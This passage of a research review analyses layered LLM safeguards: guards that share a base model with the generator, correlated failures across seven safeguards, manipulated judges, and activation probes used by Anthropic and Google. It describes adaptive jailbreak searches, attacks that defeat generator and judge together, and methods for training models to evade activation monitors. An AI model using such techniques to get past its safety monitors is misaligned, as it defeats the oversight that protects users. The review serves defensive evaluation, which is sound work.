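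This advice concerns how much the guard differs from public models, not how much it differs from the generator. A company with a private generator could follow it by building the guard from the generator's own unreleased base, but the guard and generator would then share a base. An operator who downloads another developer's guard gets a different base, but the attacker can download the same guard. McKenzie and colleagues did not test whether a private guard resists transfer better, though that is a reasonable inference from how they developed the stand-in attack.

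### Guards that answer the request

A guard built from a language model can fail by answering the request instead of judging it. Young tested ten public guards on 1,445 prompts, and two of the guards did this. Nvidia's Nemotron-Safety-8B wrote substantive answers in 13.6% of its responses, and IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B in 11.1%. Young calls this a "helpful mode" and suggests the guards were falling back on earlier training as general assistants.

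If that is right, it is a clear case of a guard keeping its base model's behaviour after guard training. It would also make the generator and guard more likely to fail together, because a request framed to get help from the generator could get help from the guard for the same reason.

This explanation is only a hypothesis. Young suggests that guards trained from scratch to classify might be less prone to the problem, but did not test any. Building a guard from an assistant can't be the whole cause, since Qwen3Guard also began as an instruction-tuned model and Young does not report the behaviour in that guard. The prompt format may contribute. When Young varied the template, 13% to 21% of Nemotron's outputs were not usable verdicts.

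The percentages are also rough. Young's software identified these failures by looking for long conversational responses, and Young checked only a sample by hand. The paper describes some outputs as complete articles, which seems inconsistent with its limit of 128 tokens (about 100 words) per response. Its counts of prompts by source add up to 1,545, not 1,445.

The harm from such a failure depends on the surrounding software. In most pipelines the user never sees what the guard writes. A program looks for "safe" or "unsafe" and acts on it. A guard that writes a phishing email instead of a verdict has in effect blocked the request if the program treats any other output as unsafe, but the request goes through if the program treats it as safe. Young warns that these guards could become a source of harmful content, but that would require the operator to show their output to users or pass it to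 another component. A fixed check on the verdict's format, like the one Wang and colleagues used, protects against the problem whatever the guard's base model.

The same study gives reason to be cautious about published scores. Qwen3Guard had the highest accuracy on prompts from public collections, at 91.0%, but scored only 33.8% on 145 prompts that Young wrote. Granite Guardian 3.2 fell much less, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Qwen3Guard may have learned the style of the public tests, or seen some of them in training.

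Some of Young's own prompts are debatable, though. In one, a person who claims to work for a vendor asks how to access the company's vendor database. A guard with no information about the company could reasonably classify this as safe. Young also ran the guards without a generator, so we can't tell from the results how many of these prompts would have led to a harmful reply.

### Manipulated judges and critics

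Some safeguards use a general-purpose model as a judge, prompting it to report its confidence that an input is an attack. *Same Model, Different Hat* (McCauley and Schulz, 2025) reports that a single input could manipulate both the generator and the judge in OpenAI's Guardrails toolkit. Their employer, HiddenLayer, sells AI security products and so has an interest in such findings. McCauley and Schulz argue that if a model is vulnerable to prompt injection, a judge built on it must be too.

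McCauley and Schulz's own example suggests a more limited conclusion, that an attacker who wants to defeat both the generator and the judge usually has to target both, even if one model fills both roles. The judge blocked the original jailbreak with 95% confidence and failed only after they changed the input to target it as well. Brown and colleagues saw the same pattern with Vicuna. McCauley and Schulz give worked examples rather than a success rate and report no test of a judge from another developer, so we don't know whether an unrelated judge would have done better.

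Researchers run a similar risk when a language model grades their experiments. To reduce it, McKenzie and colleagues showed their grader, GPT-4o, the original request instead of the attacker's version, and removed from the replies any text meant for the output guard.

In one common method, the generator writes several answers to a question, and the critic is a reward model, a model trained to score answers, which picks the best. Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2026) found in *Less Diverse, Less Safe* that manipulative inputs could lead such systems to select harmful answers, and that Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service failed to catch many of these inputs.

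One input can defeat both the generator and the critic even if they share no weakness. The attacks worked by making the candidate answers more alike as well as more harmful, and a critic that has to pick one can't choose a safe answer if the generator hasn't written any. Nahin and colleagues also tried reward models designed for safety, but these did not solve the problem. Building the critic on a different base model would not help either when no candidate is safe. The critic would need to be able to reject every candidate, which would make it a guard.

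### The missing comparison

None of these studies shows whether the base model matters, because none takes one generator and compares guards that have different base models but are alike in size and training data. The fine-tuned guards in McKenzie and colleagues' table differ in base, data, size and definition of harm, so any of these could explain why one did better than another. The prompted Qwen3 and Gemma 2 guards come closest, because they had the same instructions and similar sizes. But neither had any guard training, and their developers had trained them differently as assistants.

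Even with the right set of guards, testing only one generator would leave some doubt about why one guard misses fewer attacks than another. Suppose a Qwen guard misses 30% of the attacks that defeat a Qwen generator, and a Gemma guard trained on the same data misses 15%. The Gemma guard could be better because it doesn't share the generator's base model or because Gemma is a better base for guards in general. Running both guards with a Gemma generator would help separate these explanations. If the Gemma guard still missed half as many attacks as the Qwen guard, it would probably just be the better guard. If it now missed 30% and the Qwen guard 15%, sharing a base model would be the more likely cause.

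McKenzie and colleagues ran part of this second test. They repeated their adaptive attack with Gemma 2 9B as the generator, which shared a base model with its guards. The attack was slightly less successful than with Qwen generators, so the related pair showed no obvious extra weakness. However, the Gemma generator may have been harder to manipulate to begin with, and they did not repeat the test with Qwen3 guards.

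## Do layered safeguards fail on the same inputs more often than chance?

Engineers often estimate the strength of a layered system by multiplying its layers' miss rates, which assumes that the layers fail independently. *CivicShield* (2026), a proposed design for government chatbots, multiplies estimates from earlier studies this way and gets a combined miss rate of 0.045% for attacks that face four of its layers. The paper calls this an idealised best case and proposes a correction for correlated failures. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that everyone recommends defence in depth without saying how much a layer is worth.

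Alotaibi and Ahmed set out to measure how far real safeguards depart from this arithmetic.

### Seven safeguards, one at a time

Their main generator was Vicuna 7B, an open chat model with weak refusal training. They repeated the work on Llama 2 7B Chat, which refuses much more readily. The attacker's goals were the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set that pairs them with 100 harmless ones.

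The seven safeguards were a guard (Meta's Llama Guard 3), a filter for improbable text, a filter for unusual tokens, two probes on the generator's activations, a prompt that primes the generator to refuse, and a method that runs several altered copies of the user's prompt and goes with the majority. The researchers chose thresholds for the filters and probes that blocked about 1% of a separate set of ordinary prompts.

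They attacked each safeguard separately with an automated search that adapted to what the safeguard blocked, trying about 720 candidates per request. They ran everything three times with different random seeds. They later repeated the experiment using a language model as the attacker, with about 24 candidates per request. The table gives the results on Vicuna.

| Safeguard | First attack succeeded | Second attack succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
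|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Guard | 3% | 19% | 26% |
| Altered copies | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Improbable-text filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Unusual-token filter | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Priming prompt | 75% | 7% | 39% |

Against the first attack, only the guard made a large difference. With five of the other safeguards, the success rate stayed within the margin of error of the rate with no safeguard. The improbable-text filter blocked none of the fluent prompts that this attack produced, though it blocked every prompt in a test that used an older kind of optimised string.

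### Three meanings of "both fail"

Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities that people often treat as one. The first is how often an attacker who works on each safeguard separately can get the same harmful request past both, using a different prompt for each. The second is how often both safeguards fail on the same prompt, which is what the joint-failure formula describes. The third is how often an attacker who faces the assembled stack can get a harmful reply out of it.

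Suppose an attacker has ten harmful requests and can word each one as a story or in code. Safeguard A blocks only the code versions, and safeguard B blocks only the stories. An attacker facing A alone can get all ten requests through as stories, and one facing B alone can get them all through in code. The two safeguards therefore share every weakness by the first measure. But none of the 20 prompts gets past both, so by the second measure they never fail together.

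The operator can't predict from either number how often the stack will fail. An attacker who faces A and B together has to find a new wording that gets past both. If one exists for four of the ten requests, the stack fails on 40%, and if none exists, it fails on none. The operator also can't infer how well each safeguard works alone from seeing that the two never fail on the same prompt and that the stack holds. Two safeguards that blocked everything would produce the same results, though no request would get past either of them alone.

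### How well an attack agrees with itself

The researchers listed the requests on which each safeguard failed and correlated the lists. Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard, the correlations ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. On their own, these correlations suggest that safeguards that work in quite different ways share most of their weaknesses.

The researchers then made the same comparison between three independent runs of the attack on unprotected Vicuna and found correlations of 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, with a mean of 0.620. At a success rate of 74%, a correlation of 0.620 means that two runs both succeed on about 67 of the 100 requests and disagree on about 15. By chance alone, both would succeed on about 55. Any two runs of this attack would therefore seem to reveal a shared weakness, even with no safeguards in place.

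Five of the 15 pairs were above 0.620 and ten were below. The largest excess, 0.026, was between the two probes. That excess means very little, because the three control values differed by up to 0.094 and a typical 95% interval for a pair was 0.343 wide. The second attack gave a similar result. Its runs on unprotected Vicuna correlated at 0.296, and one pair exceeded that, by 0.030.

The safeguards' failures are still correlated, at about 0.6, so multiplying their failure rates would badly underestimate how many requests are vulnerable behind both. But the control removes the reason to blame this particular pairing, because the correlation existed before the safeguards were added.

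The control matters for how we read other work. *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble* (Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues, 2026), which seems to describe an earlier run of the same experiment, reported correlations from 0.30 to 0.75 for the same kinds of pairs. The team ran each attack once, so they had no repeat runs to compare with. The two probes correlated at 0.75, which looked like a clear case of a shared blind spot. Alotaibi and Ahmed also disclose that an earlier version of the work let searches share random numbers, so the searches against two safeguards that blocked nothing were identical and the safeguards appeared to agree almost perfectly.

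The control itself is unstable. On Vicuna, no pair exceeded it with only two runs, but five did once a third run was added. On Llama 2, the three control values were 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171. The attack worked on only about 15 requests per run there, so a few changes moved the correlation a lot, which makes the Llama 2 comparison uninformative.

### Hard requests, or a weak generator?

The obvious explanation for the correlation is the one that Eckhardt and Lee gave for unrelated programs, that some inputs are harder than others. To estimate the effect here, the researchers measured difficulty by how often the attack succeeded on unprotected Vicuna, then calculated what association was left. The usual formula for such a partial correlation is

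r = (φ − a·b) / √( (1 − a²)(1 − b²) )

where φ is the correlation between the failures of the two safeguards, and a and b are the correlations of each safeguard's failures with the measure of difficulty. If a and b are both 0.7 and φ is 0.58, r is 0.09 divided by 0.51, or about 0.18.

For the 15 pairs without the guard, the average fell from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty removed 71% of the association. A second method gave 83%. It assumes that the chance P of a successful attack depends only on the safeguard and the request:

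log( P / (1 − P) ) = α + u

Here α is how permissive the safeguard is and u is how easy the request is. In the fitted model, u had a standard deviation of 2.73. At that value, a safeguard that fails half the time on an average request would fail 94% of the time on a request one standard deviation easier and 6% of the time on one a standard deviation harder. If the safeguards shared only the difficulty of the requests, the average correlation under this model would be 0.487. The observed average was 0.585.

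These percentages are not constants. Difficulty removed 48% of the association under the second attack and 34% on Llama 2.

Calling this "difficulty" is also a problem, because the measure is how easily Vicuna can be made to comply, which depends on Vicuna as well as on the request. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), 509 prompts drew a harmful reply from at least one of seven models, but only 18 drew one from all seven. Another 43 drew harmful replies from all three Gemma models tested and from no model of any other family. The Gemma models also gave harmful replies most often, which accounts for some of that overlap, but a harmful reply that is easy to get from one family is evidently not always easy to get from another.

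Adjusting for the generator's failures can hide the effect of a shared base model. A guard that inherited the generator's weaknesses would tend to fail on the same requests as the generator. The adjustment would remove that pattern along with the effect of ordinary difficulty, so an analyst might wrongly conclude that the two shared no weaknesses.

### Safeguards that change nothing

To measure the second quantity, the researchers pooled the final prompts from all eight searches (one per safeguard and one on unprotected Vicuna) and gave every safeguard the same 800 prompts. Correlations between pairs of safeguards now ranged from 0.016 to 1.000.

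The improbable-text filter and the early-layer probe had the perfect score because neither blocked any of the 800 prompts. Vicuna's own reply came through unchanged with either one in place, so both failed on every harmful reply. The unusual-token filter blocked only seven prompts and the middle-layer probe blocked 30, while the guard blocked 786.

The researchers noticed this only because they had also scored Vicuna without any safeguard on the same prompts. For 18 of the 21 pairs, they could predict the correlation to within 0.040 just from how closely each member's results matched those of the unprotected model, so the correlation itself added almost no information. They recommend including the unprotected model in any such test.

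Excluding the guard, prompts succeeded 71.7% of the time against the safeguard they were developed for and 69.5% of the time against the others. These similar rates are not evidence that attacks transfer, because most of the safeguards left Vicuna's replies unchanged and so gave attackers little to adapt to.

The middle-layer probe blocked none of the 300 prompts that the first attack developed against it. Before the attack, it had blocked 89 of the 100 plain harmful requests at its working threshold. Given a random harmful request and a random harmless one from the benchmark, it had scored the harmful one higher 93% of the time.

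A high block rate can be just as uninformative. On Llama 2, the same kind of probe blocked 514 of the 800 shared prompts. The model's results with and without the probe still correlated at 0.965, because nearly all the blocked prompts would have failed anyway.

### The guard's failures were too few to compare

According to Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, the guard is a fine-tuned version of the pre-trained Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 2 Chat is an older Meta model, and Vicuna is another developer's fine-tuned version of an older Meta model. The guard is therefore related to both generators but shares a base model with neither. The stack included neither a guard made from the generator's own base nor a comparable guard from an unrelated developer, so we can't tell from the experiment whether either would have changed the result.

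Under the first attack, the six pairs that included the guard had very low correlations, from 0.014 to 0.110. These don't show that the guard fails independently of the other safeguards, because it failed in only nine of 300 attempts. When one safeguard fails 3% of the time and another fails 72% of the time, their correlation can't exceed about 0.11. The guard and the improbable-text filter had those failure rates and reached that maximum, which implies that the filter failed on all nine requests that the guard failed on. If their failures were independent, the expected number would be six or seven, and nine cases are too few to tell the difference.

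Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that their method works only where safeguards sometimes fail, so it says least about the ones most worth having.

With the guard in place, the second attack succeeded 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the first, even though the second attacker tried a thirtieth as many candidates. The researchers emphasise this rise, but the comparison with unprotected Vicuna is at least as important. The second attack succeeded only 22% of the time there, so the guard reduced its success rate by about an eighth, compared with about 96% for the first attack.

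The attacker searched separately in each case and could adapt to the guard, so this result doesn't mean the guard would miss seven in eight of the prompts that beat Vicuna. The researchers think the first attack's prompts looked like jailbreaks to a guard that classifies prompts by their meaning, while the second attack's prompts looked more like ordinary requests.

Unlike the guard, the priming prompt did nothing against the first attack but cut the second attack's success rate from 22% to 7%. An operator who tested only with the first attack would have kept the guard and discarded the priming prompt.

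### What got past the assembled stack

For the third quantity, the researchers used the first attack against whole stacks on Vicuna. They compared the results with a prediction, the share of requests on which every member had failed when attacked alone.

| Stack | Predicted success | Measured success | Best single member |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard | 47% | 57% | 65% |
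| Improbable-text and unusual-token filters | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and priming prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Unusual-token filter and altered copies | 59% | 66% | 65% |

The experiment detected no improvement from the full stack over the guard alone. Without the guard, every stack let through more than predicted, and none of the four pairs did better than its better member. Six safeguards together did better than the best of the six, but by less than half the predicted margin.

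Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the combined safeguards. That may be true of the six-member stack, in which some members alter the input to others. But it is a poor explanation for the two filters in the third row, which blocked almost none of the attack's prompts and had little opportunity to interact.

Random variation in the attack could produce the same gap. If two runs on unprotected Vicuna each succeed on 74% of requests and their outcomes correlate at 0.620, both succeed on only about 67%. Using that overlap to predict the attack's success against a stack of two safeguards that do nothing would give 67%, but the measured rate would be 74%. This seven-point gap is about the same as for the real pairs of safeguards. The prediction is still too optimistic, as the researchers argue, but part of the reason may be that a request looks safe when one attack search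 fails by chance.

The earlier run is another reason not to rely on either number. In that run, the predicted success rate against the six safeguards without the guard was 19%, but the attack on the assembled stack never succeeded because the search found no prompt that satisfied all six at once. The unusual-token filter probably explains the difference between the runs, since its threshold was much stricter in the earlier one. Alone, it let through only 35% of requests, compared with 74% in the later experiment. On Llama 2, attacks in the later experiment again succeeded more often than predicted against the same six safeguards, 6.3% of the time rather than 1.3%.

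### Harmless requests that no safeguard had refused

The seven-member stack refused 83% of the 100 harmless requests. When the researchers tested the members separately, 60% of the requests were refused by at least one member.

If the members had refused independently, the total would have been 81%, which suggests their false refusals overlapped a good deal. Some of this overlap came from Vicuna, which refuses eight of the 100 requests even with no safeguard, so those eight count against every member. In the earlier run, Alotaibi and colleagues found that the correlation between members' false refusals nearly disappeared when they excluded these requests. If the same eight also counted against every member in the later results, counting them only once would lower the total expected under independence from 81% to about 68%.

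The measured 83% is well above either figure for separate testing. The stack refused every request that any member had refused, plus 23 that none of them had. Separate tests couldn't have revealed those 23, because two of the members change what the generator does instead of blocking anything, and together they can cause a refusal that neither causes alone. The priming prompt makes the generator more likely to refuse, and the method with altered copies damages the wording of the request.

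The stack refused 398 of 400 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a collection designed to test for excessive refusal. Adding six safeguards to the guard raised false refusals on the matched requests from 26% to 83%, with no detectable gain against the first attack.

This isn't a fair estimate of how much usefulness layering has to sacrifice, because the stack deliberately included near-duplicates, and Alotaibi and colleagues describe it as a measuring instrument, not a recommended design. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested combinations drawn from 15 defences and found that well-chosen ones could greatly reduce attack success with little loss of usefulness. However, they dropped combinations that did badly on usefulness before testing the rest against attacks. They also measured usefulness on ordinary instructions, which are less likely to set off a safeguard than harmless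 requests chosen because they resemble harmful ones.

### Old generators and uncertain labels

Vicuna and Llama 2 are 2023 models with 7 billion parameters, and current models resist many of the attacks that work on them. When Luo and Han sent the JailbreakBench requests undisguised, up to five times each, 58% succeeded on Vicuna, 4% on Llama 2 and 5% on Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers needed a generator on which the attack often succeeded, so that there would be enough failures to correlate. It is therefore unknown whether the same pattern holds for a generator and guard in current use. Their experiment also covered only single messages, so its results don't apply to prompt injection or long conversations.

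Grading also adds uncertainty. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that only 7% of the same plain requests succeeded on unprotected Vicuna. They took one answer per request and used a different grader than Luo and Han did, so the two studies' success rates are not comparable.

Their grader, a language model, gave different verdicts on 4.7% of pairs of identical calls. It also refused to grade 240 of 8,003 replies, mostly ones where the attack had worked. A second grader from another developer judged 167 of those 240 replies harmful. Counting the refusals as failed attacks would have understated the first attack's success rate by seven to nine percentage points for each safeguard.

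One of the researchers then labelled 618 replies without seeing the grader's verdicts, focusing on the difficult ones. The researcher agreed with the grader on 79% of a small sample of replies it had graded consistently, but on only 56% of those it had graded inconsistently, which is no better than chance. The researcher also labelled more replies as harmful. Using the human labels instead lowered the control from 0.620 to 0.594, and no pair without the guard was then above the control. Errors of this size could easily change the order of the six weaker safeguards, but they are far too small to explain the guard's drop from 74% to 3%.

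## Guards that read the generator's own activations

A probe has no network of its own, so it shares more with the generator than any other guard does. Google has deployed probes in Gemini, and Anthropic has rebuilt its guards around one, which suggests that a guard can share the generator's network and still catch attacks that the generator falls for.

### How a linear probe works

The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

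p_t = σ(w · a_t + b)

for each token t. Here a_t is the list of the generator's activations at that token, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ converts the score to a number between 0 and 1. Suppose there are only two activations, (2, −1), and training has produced w = (1.5, 1) and b = −1. The score is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and p_t is about 0.73.

To train the probe, developers run the generator on examples labelled harmful or harmless and adjust w and b until the probe's outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The generator's weights stay fixed.

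The generator computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds only the work of taking a weighted sum of them. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe reading all 46 layers of a network with 4,096 activations per layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate guard with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many. But only someone who runs the generator can read its activations, so a company that rents a model from another developer usually can't add its own probe.

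### What an attack does to the activations

An input that distorts the generator's activations may also disable a probe that reads them. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack, a probe recognised plain harmful requests well but blocked none of the prompts developed against it.

A generator has to work out what a disguised request means before it can answer usefully, so the decoded meaning should be somewhere in its activations. A probe that reads those activations may therefore catch a request that a small separate guard fails to decode. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Youstra and colleagues in which probes defended better than language models against requests in cipher. The separate signals for harm and refusal that Zhao and colleagues found also support the case for probes.

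*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano et al., 2024) tested this on Llama 3 8B, using standard jailbreaks that had already succeeded against it. The probes had been trained on plain harmful and harmless text, without any jailbreaks. For the median type of jailbreak, the better probes caught over 90% of the successful attacks while flagging 1% of harmless examples. Their conditional miss rate was therefore below 10%, even though they read the activations of the same model that had failed.

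Anthropic makes a stronger claim in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a post about its own probe. It argues that an attacker who can manipulate Claude's output will find it "much harder to manipulate its internal representations". The post reports no direct test of this claim.

### Anthropic's second generation of guards

Cunningham and colleagues first attacked Anthropic's older design, in which one guard read the prompt and another read only the reply. They found that it was still vulnerable to attacks in which neither the prompt nor the reply looked harmful by itself. Such attacks can also make the generator less capable. Of two that they tested, one cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and the other cut it to 49%.

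They replaced the input and output guards with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply in the context of the prompt while the generator is still writing. The old input guard, fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku, could do this without further training. But it was larger than the old output guard and now had to read every reply, so the safeguards used 50% more compute.

To reduce compute, the researchers arranged two exchange classifiers in a cascade. A small one reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger one, which decides whether to refuse. The first stage can raise many false alarms because it doesn't refuse anything itself. It uses about a third as much compute per exchange as the second stage, which reads about 10% of the traffic. If running the larger classifier on everything takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade takes about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, and the first stage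 accounts for 77% of that. A probe is an obvious replacement for the first stage because it uses almost no compute.

Like Anthropic's earlier output guard, the probe has to judge unfinished replies after training on labels for whole exchanges. Ordinary training would push it to call the harmless opening of a harmful reply harmful too. The researchers first average the raw scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger an alarm. If z_t is this average, the training penalty is

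L = Σ_t v_t · B(y, σ(z_t)), with v_t = exp(z_t) / Σ_s exp(z_s)

where y is the label and B is the same penalty for a wrong probability that Anthropic used for its earlier guards. The weights v_t concentrate the penalty on the tokens with the highest scores. If three averaged scores are −3, −2 and 4, the third receives over 99% of the weight. In a harmful exchange, the probe can therefore give its harmless opening a low score at almost no cost. In a harmless exchange, a single confident alarm is expensive, as it would be in use.

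### Does the probe make different mistakes?

The researchers trained this probe on activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. The labels came from a classifier fine-tuned from Sonnet 4, so the probe was related to the generator in a second way. Labels from the usual synthetic data gave similar results. The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges by people trying to get help with CBRN weapons. The training data included no exchanges from these people.

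The probe let about 1.4% of attacks through. It did better than the cascade's small classifier and almost as well as the larger one, which Anthropic had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. The paper does not report how many attacks had defeated the generator, so we can't use the 1.4% to calculate the probe's miss rate for those attacks alone.

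Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier gave the best result, well ahead of either alone. Averaging the two external classifiers helped much less. The probe's ranking of the attacks also correlated less with the Haiku classifier's ranking than the two external classifiers' rankings did with each other. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the probe uses signals that the others miss. They chose the weights in each average on the test data, which inflates the results of every combination, but equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and Haiku.

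This is good evidence that a probe can complement a guard that reads text. It is weaker evidence about whether the probe fails on the same attacks as its own generator, because the correlations are between safeguards. The correlations also compare rankings of all the attacks, not just the ones that get through.

In the final system, which protects Claude Sonnet 4.5, a probe reads every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of them to a Haiku 4.5 classifier. The decision then depends on

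z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

If the probe's score is −1 (a 27% chance of harm) and the classifier's is 3 (95%), z is 0.8, or about 69%. A high classifier score can therefore outweigh a low probe score. But the classifier runs only on exchanges that the probe escalates, so an attack that keeps the probe's score below the escalation threshold gets past the whole system, even if the classifier would have given the exchange a high score. Anthropic reduces this risk by setting the threshold low, so that the probe escalates about a hundred times as many exchanges as the system blocks.

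The table compares the four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight CBRN questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost (old design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output guards | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
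| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The system saves a great deal of compute, and Anthropic puts the compute it adds at about 1% of what Claude Opus 4 uses. Its refusal rate is far below the 0.38 percentage points that the 2025 guards added, but slightly above that of the previous two systems.

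The evidence that the probe made the system harder to break is weaker. At the two-stage cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities, so finding only one could easily be luck. The designs also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed four of the eight questions partway through the series. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours of bounty work, but nobody in the bounty had fully broken the two-stage cascade either. Experts working outside the bounty later fully broke that cascade, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

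### Probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and judge only the user's input. The main difficulty was that they often failed on inputs unlike their training examples, especially very long ones.

A basic linear probe averages its scores over all the tokens. Suppose a 1,000-token input contains ten harmful tokens that score 5 each, and the rest score −1. The average is −0.94, so the probe classifies the input as safe. Taking the highest score instead would detect the harmful part, but a long input has many more tokens that could trigger a false alarm. One such design flagged 82% of long harmless inputs.

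As a compromise, the researchers chose a probe that takes a weighted average within every run of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages. An attention probe instead takes one weighted average over the whole input. The table compares these designs with Gemini models prompted to give a verdict.

| Guard | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Existing jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
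|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 16.0% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 10.6% | 33.9% | 0.2% |

The selected probe handled long inputs well despite training only on short ones. Training an attention probe on long inputs also worked, but took 22 times the resources. Conversations that become malicious over several turns remained difficult, perhaps because the training data included only 41 of them.

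Two guards that run on the same network can fail on different kinds of attack. The selected probe and the prompted Flash model use the same weights in different ways. The probe missed fewer existing jailbreaks than Flash, but Flash missed half as many of the rewritten attacks as the probe.

Another Gemini model rewrote the attacks, in what Kramár and colleagues call adaptive red teaming. It made a single attempt at each, without feedback from the guard, because the researchers had found that fresh attempts worked as well as several rounds of feedback. A persistent human attacker might do better. The researchers acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

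They then combined the probe with a prompted model. The probe classifies an input alone when its score is very low or very high, and the model classifies the rest. With Flash as the second model, the combination made fewer errors than Flash alone, though the error bars are wide enough that the improvement is uncertain. It cost about a fiftieth as much and sent Flash under a tenth of the inputs. The error measure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Both this probe and Anthropic's can let an input through on their own, but only this one can also block an input on its own.

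### Disguised activations

Bailey and colleagues also showed that an attacker can disguise a model's activations so that probes and similar monitors miss harmful behaviour. But the disguise made the model less accurate on a harder task, writing database queries.

Several later studies gave the attacker control of the model's training. *RL-Obfuscation* (Gupta, 2025) trained models to evade monitors of their activations. Monitors that judged each token separately were very vulnerable, while those that combined evidence from the whole text held up. *Neural Chameleons* (2025) trained Gemma 2 9B to evade probes for harmless properties, such as whether a text was in Finnish. When a trigger appeared in its input, the model could then also evade safety probes that were not used in its training. These attacks are a serious problem for anyone who monitors a model that someone else has fine-tuned, but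 a user who can only send messages to Claude or Gemini can't retrain the model.

These guards have had mixed results against attackers who use only prompts. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) tested probes that read the first few tokens of the reply. The probes gave partial protection against attackers who took the probes into account on a Llama model, and none on a Mistral model. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used probes to train the generator, which then gave few harmful answers under two existing attacks. The paper cautions that neither attack was adapted to the probes, so the test can't establish security.

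One proposed defence is to make the monitor depend on a secret key, so that an attacker who practises on a copy has the wrong key. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) develops this idea for attackers who know the method but can't query the monitor. But in many products, users can query it indirectly by sending messages and seeing which ones the system blocks.

### Evidence of harm, or just of refusal?

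A probe could also be redundant even when the attack isn't disguised, if it mostly detects that the generator is about to refuse. It would then flag prompts the generator was already going to refuse and miss jailbreaks that worked.

In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) compared 15 open models with monitors that read their activations in 38 different ways. They set each monitor to flag as many harmless prompts as the model refused, then measured how many harmful prompts each caught. Monitors that read activations at the last token before the reply caught 44% of harmful prompts, while the models refused 32%.

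Much of that gain was less useful than it looks. The researchers identified refusals by searching for stock phrases, and in some of the extra catches the model had refused in other words or given a watered-down answer. When one model refused a prompt and another did not, each monitor's score also tended to match its own model's decision. Monitors that read activations at the end of the user's instruction were largely independent of the decision to refuse, but they caught fewer harmful prompts than the refusals did and performed no better than simple classifiers that read only the text.

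An operator would use a monitor alongside the model's refusals, so the monitor's net gain over refusals can understate its value. Suppose a model refuses 32 of 100 harmful prompts and a monitor flags 44, including 27 of those 32. In this invented split, the net gain is 12, but the monitor catches 17 prompts that the model would have answered. Using both would also combine their false alarms.

The monitors in this study also had less information than Anthropic's probe. They read only the prompt, while Anthropic's probe also reads the reply, where the harm may become clear. A probe that reads the reply can stop it partway, even if it is too late to prevent the generator's mistake.

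Probes have therefore added protection in practice even though they share the generator's network. Anthropic's probe improved on a good external classifier, and Google's appears to have improved on the model whose activations it read. Both results concern attackers who can't see the activations, so they are less reassuring for an operator whose generator has public weights. They also don't show whether sharing the network makes a probe less effective. Researchers could test this by running a second, unrelated model over the same conversations and comparing a probe on its activations with one on the generator's, though using the second model's probe in a product would mean paying to run both models.

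## How a manipulative input spreads through a population of agents

An attacker who gets past one generator and its guard has usually compromised a single conversation. If AI agents read each other's messages, files or images, the same input can compromise many more. An infectious jailbreak is a manipulative input that makes an agent pass it on to other agents, so the attacker has to deliver it only once. Such an input would most obviously spread among many agents running the same base model, much as Geer and colleagues feared for computers that all ran Windows.

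### One image among a million agents

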